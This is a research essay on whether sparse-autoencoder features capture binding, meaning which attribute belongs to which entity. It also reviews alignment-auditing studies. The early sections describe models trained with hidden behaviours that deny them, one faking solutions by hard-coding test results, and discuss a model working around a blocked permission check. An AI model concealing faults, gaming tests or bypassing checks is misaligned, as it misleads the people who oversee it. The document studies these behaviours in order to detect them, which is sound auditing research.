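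Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents. An agent whose tools included an SAE solved the same game in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of several agents raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much individual tools help an AI investigator find a model's hidden behaviour. The main experiments used versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours and usually denied it. The investigator could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%, while SAEs gave little benefit overall.

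SAEs helped in one case. A version of PRISM-4 was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone but in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. These latents prompted the investigator to ask the model about AI policy, and its answers revealed the bias, though the latents themselves didn't show whether the model, the user or someone in a text was critical. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

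In another case, the latents pointed to programming competitions. The hidden behaviour was faking solutions to impossible problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed this behaviour.

A model's confession doesn't prove that it has the fault, either. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered the models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

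A feature can be a useful lead before anyone knows which agent it describes, provided that auditors can work that out afterwards from transcripts and behaviour. Even the poor detector in the base-rate example would cut the number of transcripts an auditor has to read for each guilty one found from about 1,000 to about 223, and the auditor would still find 90% of the guilty transcripts.

This defence is weaker for claims about why a model acted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI predict whether particular changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, then ran the changed prompts to check. The predictions were no better with an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the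 other.

The behaviours in this test were mostly simpler than those in system cards, so the tools may do better on harder cases. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that researchers often take system-card readings after the model has acted, when a latent may represent a past deception and not an intention to deceive. They recommend experiments for causal claims. For the blocked permission setting, an auditor could rerun the session with an explicit ban on workarounds. If the model then stopped, its belief that the workaround was legitimate probably influenced its original action. If it found another way round the check, that belief would offer little reassurance.

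## What binding shows about explaining models by features

An auditor can investigate an active feature without believing that features explain the whole model. People often mistake evidence for a modest version of that belief for evidence of a more ambitious one. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an SAE researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent everything this way. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one probably false.

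Binding calls for a finer division, because it affects some versions much more than others:

| Claim | Effect of binding |
|---|---|
| Activations contain meaningful directions | None, since binding vectors are further examples |
| An activation is a sparse sum of such directions | Strains the claim if markers take new values in every text |
| The list of active features is a sufficient description | Refutes the claim wherever a swapped pair has one list but two activations |
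| A model's computation consists of features acting on features | Narrows the claim to features at particular tokens, which the model often has to multiply |

### Good directions, insufficient list

A list of features is sufficient for a question if someone with only the list can answer as well as someone with the whole activation. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example where a list is not sufficient. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", it mentions features such as tennis, Djokovic, Nadal, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. All of these would also apply if Nadal had won.

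If a model marks the winner by storing it more strongly than the loser, its representations of both versions of the headline are exact sparse sums of the same two directions. The list of active features is "Djokovic, Nadal" either way, so it can't identify the winner, even though both directions are meaningful.

Peng and colleagues assume that each text's vector is exactly a sparse sum of features, so two texts with the same feature strengths must have the same vector. If the model distinguishes the two headlines, either the strengths differ or there are further features, such as "Djokovic as winner".

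Under Huang and colleagues' measure, a list of features is sufficient for pairing attributes with entities only if the activation holds no binding information beyond the list. DINOv2's patch vectors held a great deal of additional binding information, but the list in that experiment contained only colours and shapes. Defenders of features can argue in several ways that a better list, or a better use of it, would account for this information.

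### "Token positions already separate entities"

An analyst can keep each token's list separate instead of merging the lists for a whole text. If one token's list contains Alice and another's contains Bob, the two then stay apart. This defence works for the small transformer with one fact at each comma, and for image patches that each cover a single object.

It works less well for large language models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated activations by a formula based on Smolensky's products:

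$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for a word or other item, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, such as subject, and $\otimes$ is the outer product. The matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ turn the resulting table into a vector of ordinary size. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language, GPT-OSS-20B stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy when the formula's vectors replaced its own. In the best version of the formula, each token's vector included the roles of that token and all earlier tokens.

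McCoy and colleagues then edited single pairs. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the contribution of "polite" as a description of the object and added its contribution as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS behaved as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended output 90% of the time.

These edits changed the vectors of many tokens. When the researchers changed only the token in question, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less well. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mainly at its own token, while information about structure is spread across many tokens. Keeping a separate list for each token preserves word identity better than structure.

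### "A large enough dictionary can learn the pairings"

This is true when there are few items and few roles. Zhang and McCoy calculated the weights of an SAE directly from a fitted role formula, with one latent for each word in each role. Their sentences about who sees whom require only 159 latents, although nearly 30,000 sentences are possible. The SAE reconstructed 96% of the variance on average across six models. An ordinary SAE can represent any combination that has its own latent, so Koromilas and colleagues go too far when they write that its linear reconstruction cannot, in principle, represent nonlinear composition.

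Giving each combination of attributes its own latent becomes difficult as the combinations multiply. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because sparsity favours using one latent per object instead of two.

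Leask and colleagues regard the nine latents as a fault because they hide the six simpler features. *Tree SAE* (2026) likewise describes it as a problem when an SAE learns "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle". But in a picture with a blue square and a red circle, only the dictionary with nine latents shows which colour belongs to which shape. Researchers who want simple, reusable latents therefore need a different dictionary from researchers who want the pairing.

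Lewis Smith compares an ever larger catalogue of features to the number system in a story by Borges, in which a character invents a separate name for every number. The names are precise, but they don't show how the numbers relate to each other. Similarly, if a model builds "actor as subject" and "actor as object" from the same parts, a dictionary with unrelated latents for the two doesn't show what they have in common.

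McCoy and colleagues tested whether models do this. They fitted their formula without certain combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject, then applied it to sentences that contained them. If a model stored each combination separately, the formula would have no basis for predicting the ones left out. With three such combinations in a sentence, it could do no better than placing the three remaining words at random, which succeeds one time in six.

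The formula beat this kind of baseline for almost every network, except GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one small transformer that interleaved sequences. In control tests on networks with known structure, the formula generalised only for those that combined items and roles systematically. The models under study may have seen the withheld combinations in training, so this is evidence about how they store pairings, not about how well they handle new ones. It still counts against the large-dictionary defence, because a list of separate conjunctions could match familiar pairings correctly and still misdescribe how the model represents them.

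### "Binding vectors are linear, so nothing is lost in principle"

The strongest support for this defence is that a linear map can undo Smolensky's products. Let the role vectors be $r_{\text{chaser}} = (1,0)$ and $r_{\text{chased}} = (1,1)$, and store "the dog chased the cat" as

$$T = \text{dog}\; r_{\text{chaser}}^\top + \text{cat}\; r_{\text{chased}}^\top$$

Multiplying $T$ by $(1,-1)$ gives "dog", because this vector has an inner product of 1 with the chaser's role and 0 with the other role. Multiplying by $(0,1)$ gives "cat". This works as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't perpendicular. Zhang and McCoy used this procedure to calculate probes for subjects, verbs and objects, which largely matched the accuracy of trained probes.

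But information stored linearly can't always be read out linearly. Zhang and McCoy also studied small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In some of them, linear probes could not fully recover the numbers at every position. Yet when the role formula's vectors replaced the networks' own, the outputs were correct in 99.97% of cases on average, so the networks' nonlinear decoders could use information that the probes missed.

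The defence also fails for shared identifiers whose values change from text to text, because they lie in a fixed linear subspace but have no recurring direction for a dictionary to learn. Calling the whole subspace a feature may be reasonable, but results about single directions don't automatically support this broader definition. In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith warns that people often defend the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer.

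### "Pairing belongs to the circuit"

On this view, features represent the people and cities, while attention and the other layers compute who lives where. We would then not expect to find a latent for the pairing, just as we would not expect a list of numbers to have an entry for addition.

Lewis Smith gives a general reason to take this seriously. When AlphaZero chooses a chess move after a deep search, the reason may exist only in the search as a whole, with no part of the network representing it. Features may sometimes be by-products of such a process instead of its basic parts. CodeLlama is a plausible example among language models, since it seems to work out a box's contents only when asked about them.

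The defence fails where the activations already contain the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt changed a model's answers about where people lived by swapping binding vectors in the activations for the text before the question. The pairing was therefore stored before the question, so a complete account of those activations has to include it.

Even where the defence succeeds, a list of features isn't sufficient, because the analyst also needs the circuit to tell which attribute belongs to which entity. This matters for the proposal to make models safe by listing all their features and checking each one. Entries for "user", "Assistant", "approved" and "delete" would look harmless in such a list, but a model that attributes the Assistant's decision to delete a file to the user could do real damage. Lewis Smith distinguishes between finding examples of worrying behaviour, for which features may work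 well, and guaranteeing that there are none.

A narrower version of the claim about computation still holds. Kamath and colleagues already explain some attention scores by pairs of features at two tokens, so features can act on features in a way that preserves pairings. But the explanation has to include the tokens and the products, and account for information that the dictionary misses.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

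The case for explaining models by features would be stronger if SAEs converged on one set of units. Leask and colleagues call such a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members don't break down into simpler ones. They tested whether SAEs find a canonical set in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

To test whether a smaller SAE's latents were complete, researchers added latents from a larger SAE to it one at a time. Some made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented. Others improved it, so the smaller SAE had been missing some information. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half its size, including one that activated on the phrase "make sure".

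One way to test whether latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. In one such test, on a large SAE with 49,152 directions, the second SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into simpler units, including ones for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with "E". A language model that saw only descriptions of such units picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The decomposition is far from exact, since it explains only 55% of the variance of the directions.

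The best recent reply comes from Peng and colleagues, who proved that, under their assumptions, larger SAEs recover more of the same atomic features, starting with the most common. They also trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

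Broad latents sometimes disappear as SAEs grow. An SAE with 512 latents had one for words that start with "a". In an SAE with 2,048, the nearest equivalent missed most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, the SAE had both the broad latent and the specific ones. This loss of coverage went away when the smaller SAEs could use more latents at once, so overly strict sparsity probably caused it.

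The two results conflict less than they appear to. Leask and colleagues kept roughly 35 to 44 latents active per token in all their SAEs for GPT-2, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their SAEs grew. The conjunctions Leask and colleagues found may therefore result from tight sparsity. But Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested their theory on the residual stream of a language model, where most SAEs operate.

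A latent for "blue square" may therefore reflect the SAE's size and sparsity more than the model. An analyst shouldn't use the presence or absence of that combination in one dictionary to conclude whether the model binds colour to shape.

A stable set of atoms wouldn't solve the problem either. Even if every large SAE found "Djokovic as winner" and "Nadal as loser", these atoms could not show who beat whom in a text about two matches. Fodor and Pylyshyn's "John-agent" and "Mary-patient" have the same flaw.

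### Independence across time

Another difficulty concerns how SAEs treat a sequence. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, whose authors include Wattenberg and Viégas, point out that the usual sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens. In Bayesian terms, minimising it is equivalent to assuming a prior of the form

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

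where $z_t$ is the code at token $t$ and $R$ is the penalty. Because the prior is a product, the code at one token carries no information about the code at any other. It also assumes that the number of active latents follows the same distribution throughout the text.

Language model activations don't behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that describing the activation at a given position takes more dimensions as the text goes on, and that the 500 preceding vectors explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. By chance, 500 random directions would explain only about 22% of a random vector with 2,304 dimensions, the number in Gemma 2 2B's activations.

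The assumption fits binding markers poorly. If a latent for a marker is active on 1% of tokens, then under the prior, finding it at "Alice" leaves its probability at "Paris" at 1%, even if the model always gives partners the same marker. An SAE can still learn the latent, because the codes also have to reconstruct the activations, which may contain the marker at both places, but training gives no extra reward for a code that links the two tokens.

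Lubana and colleagues also prove that an accurate SAE must assign different sets of latents to some neighbouring activations if the activations near that point vary in at least as many dimensions as the number of latents the SAE can activate at once. This may partly explain why Bolik and colleagues found unstable sets of latents when they added adjectives.

Their alternative splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a sparse part that captures what is new. An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted average over earlier tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. For the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the SAE codes grouped the words according to the misleading first reading, while the predictable part reflected the correct one.

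In chat transcripts, the predictable part separated user tokens from assistant tokens more cleanly than SAE codes did, which could help auditors decide whom a feature describes. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional map of the codes, and knowing whose turn it is doesn't show whose goal or belief a token concerns. The main experiments also don't swap attributes between entities. An average over the past could mix Alice with Bob just as a plain sum does, although the attention weights might show whether "Paris" drew on Alice or Bob. *Priors in Time* calls the method a Temporal SAE in its 2026 conference version and concludes more generally that interpretability tools need assumptions that match the data.

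### Concepts, propositions and standards for features

*Priors in Time* keeps sparse codes and adds context to them. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, similarly suggests combining SAEs with binding probes. It values SAEs because they produce open-ended lists of concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. But it considers them better suited to concepts, such as "Australia" and "hot", than to propositions, such as "Australia is hot". It adds that SAEs don't obviously encode attitudes such as goals either.

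McCoy and colleagues want a larger change, in which interpretability methods treat products of items and roles as basic units. A drawback of their own method is that researchers currently have to guess the items and roles beforehand. Many different binding schemes also fit the item-role formula, so a good fit doesn't identify the one a model uses. SAEs don't require these guesses, which is an advantage when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

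Researchers have been slow to include structure in their standards for judging SAEs. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) derive five criteria for a good set of features: no redundancy, completeness, one meaning per feature, no dead units, and few active units per input. They also show that averages over all latents can mislead, because the latents that contribute most to the activations tend to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest.

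A dictionary with one latent each for Alice, Bob, Paris, London and "lives in" could meet all five criteria if the list of concepts contains only those five. It would still give the same active latents for both members of the swapped pair. A dictionary with echo features would preserve the pairing, but it would seem to break the rule against redundancy unless "Alice as the first person" counts as a separate concept. A sixth criterion could require that an analyst who sees only the dictionary's output can tell the two members of a swapped pair apart whenever the model does.
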